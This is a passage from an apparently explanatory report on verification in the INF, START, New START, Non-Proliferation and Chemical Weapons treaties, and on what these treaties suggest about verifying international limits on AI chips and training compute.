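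West Germany, which was not a party to the INF treaty, promised to scrap its 72 Pershing IA missiles, but according to *Implementing the INF-Treaty* no INF inspectors verified their destruction. The treaty allowed the Soviet SS-25 because its range was too long for the ban, but it looked so much like the banned SS-20 that it caused the treaty's hardest verification problem.

### From declaration to destruction

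Verification began with an exchange of data. Each side listed every missile and launcher it had on 1 November 1987, with the coordinates of its bases and diagrams of the sites, and then updated the list every six months. It also had to report each missile's journey within 48 hours of arrival. Even honest lists contained mistakes, and in May 1988 diplomats corrected the number of American intermediate-range missiles from 689 to 695. Baker points out that detailed declarations are useful even when a state lies, because one visit to one base can expose the lie. If a state declares only a national total, its rival has to find most of the missiles to prove the total false.

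In the baseline inspections that followed, each side checked the lists against what was on the ground. Joseph Harahan, the US inspection agency's historian, describes these inspections in *On-Site Inspections Under the INF Treaty* (1993). From 1 July 1988 the United States had 60 days to send ten-person teams to 130 Soviet sites, some in East Germany and Czechoslovakia. In the same period, Soviet teams could visit 31 American sites in Western Europe and the United States.

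Inspectors then watched the missiles being destroyed. In the first six months, each side could eliminate up to 100 missiles by launching them. The last SS-20 was destroyed on 11 May 1991, three weeks before the deadline. When a base closed, the other side had 60 days to confirm that the missiles and their support structures were gone.

Short-notice visits were meant to stop either side from bringing missiles back. The inspecting side gave at least 16 hours' warning, but did not have to name the site until at least four hours after its team was due to land. The host then had one hour to stop any missile from leaving the site and nine hours to get the inspectors there. Each side could make 20 such visits a year for three years, then 15 a year for five years and ten a year for the last five, 185 in all.

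These inspectors could visit only sites the host had declared, and missile factories were excluded. General Roland Lajoie, the first director of the American inspection agency, said the system was "not an anytime/anywhere regime". If one side had hidden missiles in an undeclared warehouse, the other would have had to find them with satellites or spies.

### What an inspector could measure

Inspectors carried tape measures, scales and radiation detectors. Only their hosts could take photographs, which they did on request with the inspectors' instant camera, and each side kept a print. Inspectors could look inside any building, vehicle or container big enough to hold a banned item, but had no right to enter smaller spaces. They could examine a missile only from the outside.

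An inspector could therefore learn how many missiles a base held and how long and wide they were, but not how their engines, guidance systems or warheads worked. Rules that let inspectors check one fact at a site while unrelated secrets stay covered are called managed access. They eased the transparency-security trade-off but did not remove it, since each side still had to show its rival exactly where its missiles were. Egel and Vaynman (2021) add in *Reconsidering Arms Control Orthodoxy* that Soviet leaders had come to think in the mid-1980s that they needed less secrecy around military sites. Without that change, the same rules might not have been enough.

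### Outside the factory gate

The Soviet Union intended to keep building the SS-25 at Votkinsk, a closed city in the Urals where it had also assembled the SS-20. The two missiles had similar-looking first stages and travelled in similar canisters on similar railcars. The clearest differences were inside the canister, where the SS-25 had three stages to the SS-20's two and a second stage that was 20 centimetres longer.

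The negotiators agreed to station up to 30 American inspectors permanently at the factory's exits. Any vehicle large enough to carry an SS-20 had to leave through one gate, and the Soviet side had to declare what was in it. The Americans could weigh and measure the vehicle and use an imaging machine to see the outline of a missile inside its canister. Eight times a year, they could have a canister opened at the front to measure the missile's stages without removing it. They could patrol the perimeter but never enter the plant. The embedded evaluators now proposed for AI companies would see far more, since they would be outside assessors with access like an employee's.

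The United States made no missile that raised the same problem. For reciprocity, it let Soviet inspectors monitor the gates of a plant in Magna, Utah, which had made rocket motors for the Pershing II until 1987. Harahan reports that 400 to 500 vehicles a week went in and out of the fenced area, where the plant was still making other motors. The inspectors watched all departing traffic but could inspect only vehicles with cargo larger than a Pershing II first stage, so most of the plant's work continued without interruption.

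Early American estimates were that inspection would take up to 400 staff and more than $120 million a year. New START dropped factory monitoring, reportedly because it had proved expensive and not very useful.

### Leaving the satellites alone

Inspectors saw only declared sites, so the treaty also protected the satellites and other "national technical means" that each side used to look everywhere else. One clause banned interfering with these systems, for example by jamming a satellite. Another banned concealment that would stop either side from using them to check compliance, such as hanging nets over mobile missiles, but it allowed ordinary military cover, including shelters that protected missiles from the weather.

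That exception was a problem at SS-25 bases, because satellites cannot see through shelter roofs. Each side could therefore ask the other, up to six times a year, to open a base for long-range mobile missiles. The host then had six hours to slide back the roofs and display the missiles in the open. START applied the same principle to flight tests. It banned encrypting the performance data that missiles radio back during a test, with up to 11 exceptions a year.

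A promise not to interfere gives a rival no new access, which may be why states accept it readily. Rose Gottemoeller, who led the US negotiating team for New START, recalled that it was one of the first and easiest points to settle.

### Counting launchers and warheads

START and New START allowed each side to keep a long-range arsenal, so inspectors had to check numbers rather than look for banned missiles. START capped each side at 1,600 long-range missiles and bombers and 6,000 warheads. Satellites could not see how many warheads were under a missile's nose cone, so negotiators assigned a number of warheads to each type of missile and multiplied it by the number of missiles of that type. Inspectors could check selected missiles to confirm that they carried no more than the assigned number.

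New START lowered the limits to 700 deployed missiles and bombers, 800 launchers and bombers, deployed or not, and 1,550 deployed warheads. It also replaced the assigned number of warheads per missile with a count of the warheads actually on it. Inspectors chose a missile, and the host opened its front and draped the warheads in a soft cover so that inspectors could count the bumps without seeing the design.

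Opening a few missiles a year can deter large-scale cheating. Suppose one missile in ten secretly carries an extra warhead, and inspectors open ten missiles a year at random. They would have about a 65% chance of finding at least one violation in the first year and a 96% chance within three years. If a country cheated on just one or two missiles out of several hundred, inspectors would probably miss it, but a violation that small would hardly change the military balance.

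Baker puts the annual inspection quotas in the three treaties at between 10 and 28. New START allowed each side 18 inspections a year. The two countries had carried out a total of 328 when the pandemic stopped inspections in 2020, about as many as the quotas allowed over nine years. Under START, a country could suspend almost all inspections while it dispersed its forces in a crisis. Neither government would accept a rule that might expose its missiles to attack, even though a crisis is when the other side would most want to know where they were.

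### The missile that breached INF

Inspections under the INF Treaty ended in 2001, after 13 years, but the ban itself had no end date. Russia later developed a ground-launched cruise missile that American officials call the SSC-8. In its compliance reports from 2014 onwards, the State Department accused Russia of violating the treaty, as Russia Matters records. Russia denied this and made its own accusations, including that American armed drones counted as banned cruise missiles.

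Baker estimates that the accusation came about five years after Russia began developing the missile. The treaty's wording may explain part of the delay, because it let a country test a cruise missile meant for ships or aircraft from a fixed launcher on land. The SSC-8 was reportedly a land version of the ship-launched Kalibr, so its early tests could have looked like tests of a legal missile. Baker still judges American monitoring adequate on balance, because Russia had reportedly deployed fewer than 100 of the missiles five years after the first accusation. More inspections might not have helped, since inspectors could visit only declared sites.

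Detecting the violation did not bring Russia back into compliance. President Trump announced on 20 October 2018 that the United States would leave the INF Treaty. The United States gave formal notice on 2 February 2019, and the treaty lapsed on 2 August, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* (2019).

### The end of New START

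New START failed more openly. Its inspections stopped during the pandemic and never resumed, although the International Atomic Energy Agency continued its nuclear inspections throughout. In February 2023 President Putin suspended Russia's participation, saying that Russia could not admit American inspectors while NATO countries sought its defeat in Ukraine. The Republic reports that the Kremlin still promised to keep to the treaty's limits.

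In September 2025 Russia offered to keep observing the treaty's limits, without verification, for a year after it expired. President Trump said this sounded like a good idea, but the United States never responded, according to Liang's *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty* (2026). The treaty expired on 5 February 2026 with no successor. That day Trump called for a new and better treaty, but the Arms Control Association's *The End of New START and What’s Next?* (2026) found no negotiations under way. The two countries hold roughly 90% of the world's nuclear warheads.

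### Do treaties bind only the honest?

Sceptics take this record as proof that arms control fails against the rivals it is meant for. In *Why Arms Control Must Fail*, Trachtenberg (2025), a former Pentagon official, argues that the United States wants to preserve the existing order, while Russia and China want to overturn it and are building up their forces to do so. On this view, a treaty restrains the side that was going to comply anyway, while the other side cheats. Trachtenberg cites the strategist Colin Gray's maxim that arms control works best when it is needed least, along with a long list of Soviet and Russian violations.

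The last years of the INF Treaty fit this argument, since the United States kept to the ban for more than four years after it first accused Russia of breaking it. The earlier years fit much less well. The Soviet Union destroyed more than twice as many missiles as the United States, with American inspectors watching. Both sides met START's final limits in 2001, and the State Department confirmed Russian compliance with New START year after year until the dispute over inspections. Across the three treaties, Baker finds only one case in which a government alleged a serious secret violation, which concerned the SSC-8 missile.

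Egel and Vaynman also argue that past cheating does not rule out future agreements. When the two sides negotiated the INF Treaty, the Soviet Union was already breaking the 1972 treaty on missile defences with a large radar at Krasnoyarsk. Egel and Vaynman count the SS-25, the missile that American inspectors spent years checking at Votkinsk, as a violation of SALT II, a 1979 agreement that the United States never ratified.

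Inspection under the 1987 INF Treaty gave the United States grounds to scrap its own missiles even if Gorbachev was already willing to cut his, because it had no reason to take his word for it. The record can't settle whether he wanted to cut his forces anyway, which would make 1987 one of the times when arms control was needed least. The treaty also could not ensure that a later Russian government would remain willing to limit its forces.

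### Why missiles were an easier case

Baker reviewed nuclear verification, mainly as a contractor for OpenAI, and drew a cautiously hopeful lesson for AI. The strongest system in each family of nuclear treaties has had no known major failure, and each grew out of a weaker one. The superpowers first relied on satellites alone, then accepted inspections of intermediate-range missiles, and only later allowed inspections of their long-range forces. Baker concludes that governments could verify rules on large training runs if they first developed ways to inspect AI chips without exposing secrets and set up a limited system that they could expand later. However, the lack of known failures is weaker evidence than it seems, because hardly anyone is known to have tried to evade the strongest systems.

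Missiles were also unusually easy to check this way. They are large, and few enough to count one by one. Inspectors could tell most types apart with a tape measure, but at Votkinsk, where measuring was not enough, the two sides needed a permanent team and an imaging machine. AI chips can carry serial numbers as missiles do, and inspectors could count them in much the same way. But a count would not show what the chips were computing, and Baker acknowledges that nuclear arms control offers no obvious model for checking software.

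The INF Treaty also disrupted almost no civilian activity, because only the armed forces used missiles such as the SS-20. The two governments could therefore ban and destroy every missile of a given type. A ban that broad on advanced AI chips would also stop the medical research, software and other civilian work that runs on them.

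## The Non-Proliferation Treaty: civilian nuclear energy in exchange for inspection

An enrichment plant that makes fuel for power stations can also make the uranium for a bomb's core. A ban as complete as the INF Treaty's would therefore have required governments to give up nuclear power, medical isotopes and research. The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) opened for signature in 1968 and took effect in 1970. Under it, most members renounce nuclear weapons and admit inspectors but keep their civilian nuclear industries.

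### The Baruch Plan

The United States had taken a far more ambitious plan to the United Nations in 1946. Bernard Baruch, the American delegate, proposed that countries hand over all dangerous nuclear work to an international organisation, which would also control uranium and other raw materials. The plan built on the Acheson-Lilienthal Report, which American officials and scientists had written earlier that year.

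International ownership would have made cheating easier to recognise, because any national enrichment plant would have been a violation and inspectors would not have had to judge its purpose. But governments would have lost control of an industry that many expected to power their economies.

The plan failed. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history, and two of them explain the failure differently. Zaidi and Dafoe point to Cold War tensions, fears for national sovereignty, excessive secrecy and American domestic politics. Boudreaux and colleagues stress that the Soviet Union saw the plan as an attempt to make American dominance permanent. It had some reason to, since the United States would have kept its bombs until the control system was working, while the Soviet Union would have had to open its territory and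 give up building its own bomb.

Zaidi and Dafoe also argue that the shock of the atomic bomb led influential people between 1944 and 1951 to seriously consider radical proposals that would normally have seemed naive. That doesn't mean the two sides were ever close to a deal.

### The bargain of 1968

Boudreaux and colleagues think the NPT became possible only once the superpowers could destroy each other and both wanted to keep other countries from getting the bomb. The treaty left nuclear industries under national control. It let the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China, which had all tested a bomb before 1967, keep their weapons. Every other member promised never to acquire any and to accept inspection of its nuclear material. Article IV recognises a right to civilian nuclear energy, and Article VI commits all members to negotiate in good faith towards nuclear disarmament.

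Many countries thought this unfair. Argentina called it "the disarmament of the disarmed", according to the Arms Control Association's *The NPT at 50*. But the unequal terms probably made agreement easier, because no nuclear power had to give up anything immediately. For the other members, the most tangible benefit has been technical help. Carl Robichaud, who works on nuclear risk at the charity Longview Philanthropy, says in CyberScoop's *Does the world need an arms control treaty for AI?* that most states support the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) for its help with everything from radiotherapy to power stations.

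Article IV does not forbid any particular civilian technology. A member may enrich uranium or extract plutonium from used reactor fuel (reprocessing) if it declares the work and keeps it peaceful. It can therefore lawfully acquire much of what it would need for a bomb and then leave the treaty on three months' notice, which is the NPT's version of the breakout problem.

### What inspectors count

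The IAEA calls its checks safeguards. Each member state without nuclear weapons declares all its nuclear material and describes the plants that handle it. Plant operators record every delivery, shipment and loss, and IAEA inspectors compare those records with their own counts, weights and samples. Between visits, cameras monitor the material, and seals show whether anyone has opened a container or a reactor core.

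Most reactors are fairly easy to check because their fuel comes in separate assemblies that inspectors can count, and none should be missing. Enrichment and reprocessing plants are harder to check because they handle material as gas, liquid and powder. Some of it sticks to the pipes, and every measurement has some error.

Inspectors use the "significant quantity" to decide how much missing material matters. It is roughly the amount a country might be able to make one bomb from, allowing for manufacturing losses. The IAEA's safeguards glossary lists these quantities and estimates how quickly a country could turn each material into metal parts for a weapon. Only uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction, counts towards the uranium figures.

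| Material | Significant quantity | Time to make bomb parts |
|---|---|---|
| Uranium metal enriched to 20% or more | 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days |
| Pure plutonium compounds | 8 kg of plutonium | 1–3 weeks |
| Plutonium still in used fuel | 8 kg of plutonium | 1–3 months |
| Uranium enriched to less than 20% | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months |

These times assume that the country has already built its conversion plants and tested the rest of the bomb. The IAEA uses them to help decide how often to inspect. It traditionally aimed to detect a diversion of separated plutonium or highly enriched uranium within about a month, of used fuel within three months, and of low-enriched uranium within a year. A well-prepared country could therefore finish converting separated plutonium before the monthly check. Other governments may have very little time to respond, even when inspectors do their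 job perfectly.

Cheats can also try to fool the inspectors. The glossary's examples include falsifying records, replacing real fuel assemblies with dummies, and borrowing material from another plant during an inspection.

### Weighing a shortfall against measurement error

At a plant that handles loose material, inspectors compare what should be there with what they find. The difference is "material unaccounted for", or MUF:

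MUF = (*P*B + *X* − *Y*) − *P*E

*P*B is the stock at the start of the period, *X* is what came in, *Y* is what went out, and *P*E is the stock at the end.

Suppose a very large reprocessing plant starts the year with 500 kg of plutonium, adds 8,000 kg and ships 7,900 kg. It should have 600 kg left, but inspectors measure only 500 kg. The missing 100 kg would be more than enough for 12 bombs.

The IAEA's glossary gives an expected standard error of 1% when a plutonium reprocessing plant accounts for its material, which is 80 kg for 8,000 kg. The 100 kg shortfall is therefore 1.25 standard errors. If the errors follow a bell curve, a plant with no theft would show a shortfall at least this large about one year in ten. Inspectors would investigate, but they could not accuse anyone on this evidence alone.

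To keep false alarms to 5% of years when nothing is stolen, inspectors would have to set the alarm threshold at 132 kg of apparently missing material. Stealing 8 kg, enough for one bomb, would then raise the chance of an alarm only from 5% to about 6%. A thief would have to take about 263 kg for the alarm to be 95% likely to go off.

Balancing the books every month reduces the error on each balance to about 7 kg, so a sudden theft of 8 kg would be easier to notice. But twelve balances a year also produce more false alarms, and a thief who took two-thirds of a kilogram a month would still be very hard to detect.

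Real plants have had such shortfalls. A plant at Tokaimura, Japan, had extracted 6,890 kg of plutonium since 1977, which Dawn reported was 206 kg, or about 3%, less than expected. A Japanese official attributed the gap mostly to measurement problems and miscalculation. This explanation is plausible because operators used a formula to estimate the plutonium in used fuel. In 1980 the GAO, an audit agency of the US Congress, put the average error of such estimates in the United States at about 10%. Sellafield in Britain could not account for nearly 30 kg of plutonium, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Plant Can’t Account for 66 Pounds of Plutonium*. The British authorities said this was within international standards and found no evidence of a real loss.

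Early studies had predicted the difficulty. One study held by the NRC, the American nuclear regulator, found that inspectors could not meet their goals for detecting slow diversion even at a plant handling 1,500 kg of plutonium a year, unless its designers added features to help them. Plants handling 8,000 to 10,000 kg a year would need further improvements. The Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran and Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion* concludes that governments should forbid commercial plutonium plants and large enrichment plants unless inspectors can give highly credible assurance that they would detect any significant diversion.

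The arithmetic supports the critics if accounting is the only safeguard. But a thief must also get the plutonium past cameras, seals and inspectors, which the calculation leaves out. A ban would also prohibit activities that many members regard as their right under Article IV.

### Iraq and the Additional Protocol

Accounting doesn't cover material that a country never declares. Iraq was a member of the NPT, and IAEA inspectors regularly visited its declared reactors. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors with much wider powers discovered that Iraq had been secretly trying to enrich uranium, partly in other buildings at a site the IAEA already visited. Earlier inspectors had mainly checked that Iraq's declarations were correct, and had few ways to find out whether they were complete.

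In 1993 the IAEA began a programme to fix this. It could make some of the changes under its existing powers, but others needed new legal authority. In 1997 it adopted a model Additional Protocol, which each country can choose to accept. Countries that accept it must report more of their nuclear research, as well as exports of specialised equipment and of materials such as the very pure graphite that some reactors need. Inspectors can also visit more places and wipe surfaces for dust, since tiny traces of uranium or plutonium may reveal undeclared work.

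By 2024, 137 of the 182 countries with comprehensive safeguards agreements also had an Additional Protocol in force, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*. The IAEA concluded that all nuclear material was in peaceful use in 75 of those 137 countries. For 61 others, it could conclude this only about declared material. Even the stronger conclusion means only that inspectors found no sign of secret nuclear work, which doesn't prove there was none. The remaining 45 countries did not have the protocol in force, although it was the main safeguards reform after the discovery of Iraq's secret nuclear program.

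### North Korea and Iran

In North Korea, inspectors found evidence of cheating early. In 1992 they analyzed samples and found that the country had separated plutonium more often than it had declared. North Korea refused to let them visit two suspected waste sites and in 1993 announced that it would leave the NPT. It suspended that decision during talks with the United States, but left in January 2003 and tested its first bomb in October 2006.

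North Korea is the only country to have withdrawn from the treaty. According to *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, no country has produced nuclear weapons while subject to the treaty and its safeguards. That is a real but narrow achievement, since Iraq worked towards a bomb and North Korea separated plutonium while they were members.

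In 2002 an opposition group, the National Council of Resistance of Iran, exposed Iran's secret nuclear work. IAEA inspectors then found that Iran had broken its obligations. The IAEA cannot punish anyone itself, as Wasil, Barnett and colleagues explain in *Governing dual-use technologies* (2024). Its 35-country board can refer a case to the UN Security Council, which can impose sanctions or authorise force. The Council imposed sanctions on Iran, and in 2015 Iran agreed with six powers to limit its programme and accept extensive inspections in return for sanctions relief.

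The United States left the Iran nuclear deal in 2018. The Trump administration argued that the deal's nuclear limits were too weak and that it did not address Iran's missiles or its part in regional conflicts. IAEA reports show that Iran kept complying at first, then reduced its compliance as the United States tightened sanctions. More inspectors would not have saved the deal, because inspectors were already reporting compliance when it started to collapse.

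The United States and Israel later attacked Iran's nuclear facilities. Perry World House (2026), a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, judges that the two countries' efforts to destroy the facilities and force Iran to give up its programme through negotiation have not succeeded so far.

### The 2026 review conference

Members meet roughly every five years to review the treaty. In New York on 22 May 2026, after four weeks of talks, they failed to agree on a final document for the third time in a row. The conference president had revised the draft four times. The United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026) describes what negotiators had removed or weakened by then, including criticism of growing arsenals, a call for a successor to New START, and language on giving up the first use of nuclear weapons. They had also removed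 the references to North Korea's nuclear programme.

The final dispute was over a sentence saying that Iran could never seek, develop or acquire nuclear weapons. The American delegate accused Iran of holding the conference hostage. The Arms Control Association's *States Reaffirm Importance of Nonproliferation Treaty, But U.S.-Iran Dispute Blocks Consensus Outcome* (2026) instead blames the deadlock on wording about Iran that the United States had insisted on. Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) argues that the five recognised nuclear powers' refusal to talk seriously about disarmament also held up progress.

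Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, pointed out that members' legal obligations still apply. She also warned the nuclear powers not to assume that other countries will keep their side of the bargain if the nuclear powers neglect theirs. The warning is reasonable, though there is little sign so far of members leaving for that reason. Members without nuclear weapons have complained about slow disarmament since the beginning, and the only one to leave had been caught hiding plutonium.

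### Does membership make a difference?

Nine countries have nuclear weapons, well below the 15 to 25 that Kennedy had feared. They are the five that the treaty recognises; India, Pakistan and Israel, which never joined; and North Korea. That comparison alone does not show that the NPT worked. American alliances protected many countries that might otherwise have wanted a bomb, and building one is expensive. Kennedy's forecast may also have been too gloomy. Other forecasts were too optimistic. President Truman and many of his aides convinced themselves that the Soviet Union would need decades to build a bomb, but it tested one in 1949.

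According to CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT’s Effect on Nuclear Proliferation*, six of 13 statistical studies found less proliferation among treaty members than non-members, while the other seven found mixed results or no significant relationship. Nuclear weapons programmes are few and secret, so redating one or two of them can alter a study's result.

A more basic problem is that countries choose whether to join. Suppose 90 out of 100 countries never wanted a bomb and all joined, while the ten that wanted one stayed out. The members would have a perfect record even if the treaty had changed nothing. Other countries may have wanted a bomb but joined under pressure from allies, and inspections and the threat of sanctions may then have kept them from building one. Others may have joined under one government and regretted it under the next, but stayed because expelling the inspectors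 would have revealed their plans. These countries can look alike from the outside, especially since those that want a bomb have reason to hide it.

Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu tried to address this problem in *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?* (2016). They treated each country in each year as one observation and estimated how likely the country was to ratify the NPT, given what they could measure about it. They then matched members with non-members that were similar on this and other measures, and compared how often each group sought or acquired nuclear weapons. They estimated the yearly probability of seeking nuclear weapons at 6.65% for non-members and 1.14% for members.

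Matching can only account for what researchers can measure. If members were privately less interested in nuclear weapons before joining than the non-members they were matched with, the study would wrongly attribute the effect of that difference to the treaty. Fuhrmann and Lupu found that only a large hidden difference would reverse the direction of their result. A smaller one could still mean that the true effect is well below sixfold. Their study is good evidence that membership discourages some countries from pursuing nuclear weapons, but the size of the effect is much less certain.

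A later study, summarised by the Rising Powers Initiative, found that the non-proliferation regime discourages countries without a weapons programme from starting one, but makes countries that already have one less likely to give it up. It also found that countries with the technical ability to build a bomb are more likely to pursue one, but also more likely to stop, since they could restart cheaply. The help and freedom that attract countries to the NPT may therefore also bring some of them closer to a weapon.

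### Chips and fissile material

Advanced chips are AI's closest counterpart to enriched uranium and plutonium. A handful of companies make them, and in 2023 Nvidia dominated the top of the market. When the United States restricted exports of chips and chipmaking machines to China from October 2022, it relied on cooperation from the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. Sastry and colleagues, whose work Hatz reviews, recommend controlling chips because data and algorithms are much harder to control.

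Counting chips should also be easier than measuring plutonium. Chips are separate items, like fuel assemblies, so an honest count should balance exactly, without the 80 kg error at a large reprocessing plant. But chips give off no radiation, so hidden ones are harder to detect.

The comparison fails once training is over, because anyone who obtains a trained model can copy it, while a country that receives one nuclear bomb has only that bomb. In another work that Hatz covers, Toby Ord notes that Soviet spies got into the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the first American bombs. He expects the key ideas behind powerful AI to leak at a similar rate even if developers matched that project's security.

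Limits on chips may also become less effective as software improves. The IAEA can keep using 8 kg of plutonium as its yardstick because the physics of a bomb does not change. But better algorithms let AI developers get more capability from less computing, as Lennart Heim, a researcher on computing and AI policy, told CyberScoop. A fixed limit on training compute would therefore allow ever more capable models, and regulators would have to keep lowering it to hold capability steady. Eventually, the limit might become so low that it covers many ordinary uses of computers.

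Nuclear material has fewer uses than AI chips. Governments can leave power stations running while they watch the relatively few plants that enrich uranium or separate plutonium, but the chips that train the most capable models also do ordinary civilian work. Governments build and guard nuclear weapons, whereas private companies lead AI development, as McNamara (2024) emphasises in *Nuclear arms control policies and safety in artificial intelligence*. An AI version of the NPT would therefore need to bind companies as well as countries, and inspectors might see information that those companies' profits depend on.

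### The dispute over the nuclear analogy

In 2023 OpenAI called for something like an IAEA for AI, and the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, backed the idea. In CyberScoop, Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, outlined a bargain much like the one in Article IV. Governments would control who gets advanced chips, license the data centres used to train models and monitor whoever trains the most capable models. Countries that joined would get easier access to those models for peaceful work such as scientific research.

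Robichaud doubts that this offer would attract many countries. Nuclear power takes a lot of money and expertise, so the IAEA's help is valuable, but AI companies may sell their products everywhere without an international agency. The offer would be more attractive if developers kept their strongest models off the open market.

Critics also point out that nobody has seen an AI disaster comparable to Hiroshima, which convinced governments of the danger of nuclear weapons. Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher who was then on OpenAI's board, acknowledged in 2023 that talk of strong international controls might be ahead of its time, but asked whether the world had to wait for a catastrophe first. Other critics doubt that an agency like the IAEA could keep up with software that changes so fast. According to McNamara, some consider nuclear history a distraction from the new rules that AI needs.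 McNamara thinks this history still has some use and favours reciprocal steps, in which rival powers each give up unsafe AI practices.

Hatz answers the critics by arguing that the analogy can be useful even where the two technologies differ, because nuclear history supplies concepts such as deterrence, shows which policies are likely to fail, and makes ambitious proposals easier to discuss. Boudreaux and colleagues, for example, conclude from the Baruch Plan that rivals will not regard an AI agreement as fair if it locks in one country's lead. This defence is persuasive, and such a warning can help negotiators avoid a mistake. But people who want an IAEA for AI need more from the analogy, because the warning gives no reason to expect that inspectors could check AI as they check uranium.

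Robert Trager, a political scientist who studies the governance of new technology, objects that he knows of no case in which major powers agreed to limit a technology they considered vital to their security and could not replace with another weapon. The NPT is no exception, because the five recognised nuclear powers kept their bombs and most of the countries it restrains never had any. An AI agreement on the same model might stop the most capable systems from spreading to more countries and groups, but it would leave the United States and China free to keep racing each other.

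## The Chemical Weapons Convention: banning weapons inside a working chemical industry

The Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) took effect in April 1997 and, unlike the NPT, bans the weapons for every member, including the great powers. The United States and Russia, which held more than 90% of the declared stocks, both had to destroy them. Because both could rely on nuclear weapons instead, the treaty does not answer Trager's objection. But it does deal with a problem close to the one AI poses. Thousands of civilian plants make or use chemicals that could go into weapons, and no government wanted to close them.

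### A ban on purposes

The treaty defines chemical weapons as toxic chemicals and their precursors (the ingredients for making them), "except where intended for purposes not prohibited under this Convention" (text from the legal database PacLII). The types and quantities must also fit the permitted purpose. This rule, called the general purpose criterion, allows chemicals for industry, farming, medicine, research, protection against chemical weapons and law enforcement. A cylinder of chlorine is legal at a waterworks, but becomes a chemical weapon if an air force loads it onto a helicopter to drop on a village.

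The rule covers poisons that the negotiators never thought of. In February 2026 five European governments announced that the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny, who died in prison in 2024, had been poisoned with epibatidine. This toxin comes from a South American frog, and chemists have synthesised it since the 1990s while looking for new painkillers. It is on none of the treaty's lists. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) carries out the treaty's inspections. Its head replied in the *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2026) that any toxic chemical used to kill or harm people is a chemical weapon, whatever its origin.

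A ban on purposes leaves room for argument about which purposes are permitted. In 2002 Russian forces pumped a drug related to fentanyl into a Moscow theatre to end a hostage siege, and more than 120 hostages died. Russia could call this law enforcement, a purpose the convention permits. It took until 2021 for members to vote that law enforcement does not cover spraying such drugs as an aerosol.

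### Lighter duties for more useful chemicals

Inspectors can't check the purpose of every chemical in every factory, so the treaty also has three lists, called schedules. The UK government (2016) explains in a guide for inspected plants that the schedules roughly reflect a chemical's commercial use and its relevance to warfare. Schedule 1 contains nerve agents and other chemicals with almost no civilian use. A country may hold at most one tonne of them in total, for research, medicine or protection. Schedule 2 chemicals have some commercial uses, and industry makes Schedule 3 chemicals in bulk. Further rules cover plants that make large amounts of unlisted organic chemicals, because some of those plants could switch to making weapons.

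The thresholds below apply to a single plant over one year. They come from the treaty's *Annex on Implementation and Verification* and from related rules reproduced by FAS, an American scientists' group, and NACWC, India's national authority for the treaty.

| Category | Example | Plant must declare above | Inspectors may visit above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | Sarin | 100 g, or any amount made for defence research | Same |
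| Schedule 2 | Thiodiglycol, used in inks and in making mustard gas | 1 kg to 1 tonne, depending on the chemical | 10 kg to 10 tonnes |
| Schedule 3 | Phosgene | 30 tonnes | 200 tonnes |
| Unlisted organic chemicals | Many solvents and pesticides | 200 tonnes, or 30 if they contain phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine | 200 tonnes |

Phosgene caused most of the gas deaths in the First World War. Today manufacturers use it to make polyurethane foam and polycarbonate, the clear plastic in safety glasses. They usually produce it on site because it is dangerous to transport.

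Suppose three plants make 20, 150 and 60,000 tonnes of phosgene a year. The smallest doesn't have to be declared. The other two must each send their government a yearly declaration, and the largest is also subject to routine inspections. Each declaration gives the plant's address, the building where the phosgene is made, what the phosgene is for and the approximate amount. The government passes this to the OPCW within 90 days of the end of the year, and it must also declare planned production 60 days before the year begins. If a company later adds a production run, the government must declare it at least five days before the run starts.

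The large plant reports only that it makes between 10,000 and 100,000 tonnes. One per cent of its output would be 600 tonnes, almost half the weight of the entire chemical arsenal that Syria declared in 2013. The OPCW therefore cannot account for phosgene as the IAEA accounts for plutonium, and the treaty doesn't require it to. Phosgene is a poor weapon against soldiers with gas masks, and a country would also need shells or bombs to deliver it, which the treaty bans separately. Inspectors at a phosgene plant check in particular that nobody is making nerve agents or other Schedule 1 chemicals.

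### Twenty-four hours at a chemical plant

OPCW software picks Schedule 3 plants for inspection at random, taking into account geography and what the OPCW knows about each site. The government gets at least 120 hours' notice. According to a guide by NACWC, when the inspectors arrive, the plant's managers brief them for up to three hours on the site, its safety rules and which information is confidential.

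The inspectors then walk through the declared plant. They may look at the places where raw materials arrive, the pipes feeding the reaction vessel, the outside of the vessel, the control equipment and the waste treatment. They need the host government's agreement to see records or other parts of the site. They can take samples to check for undeclared scheduled chemicals, but can send them to an outside laboratory only if the host agrees. The visit lasts no more than 24 hours unless both sides agree to extend it. For Schedule 2 plants, the notice is shorter, at 48 hours, and inspectors can stay for 96 hours.

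The inspectors go over their preliminary findings with the plant and the government before they leave. They write a confidential final report within ten days, and the government can add comments.

These limits are one form of managed access, and the sampling equipment offers another. Inspectors identify chemicals with a mass spectrometer, which breaks molecules into fragments and weighs them. They can set its software to report only matches with an approved list, so it can show whether sarin is present without revealing the recipe for a new drug. This is close to Coe and Vaynman's suggestion of a neutral inspector who answers only yes or no. But software set this way would also fail to report a nerve agent that isn't on the list.

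Routine inspections are rare in countries with large chemical industries. Each year, a country can receive three inspections plus 5% of its number of declared sites, up to a maximum of 20, across all its Schedule 3 plants and plants making unlisted chemicals. A country with 100 such sites could get at most eight inspections a year. A country with 1,000 could get at most 20, so an average site would be inspected once in 50 years. Inspections this rare would do little to deter a company acting alone, and even less to deter a government, which could use a site it had never declared.

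### Why chemical companies supported the treaty

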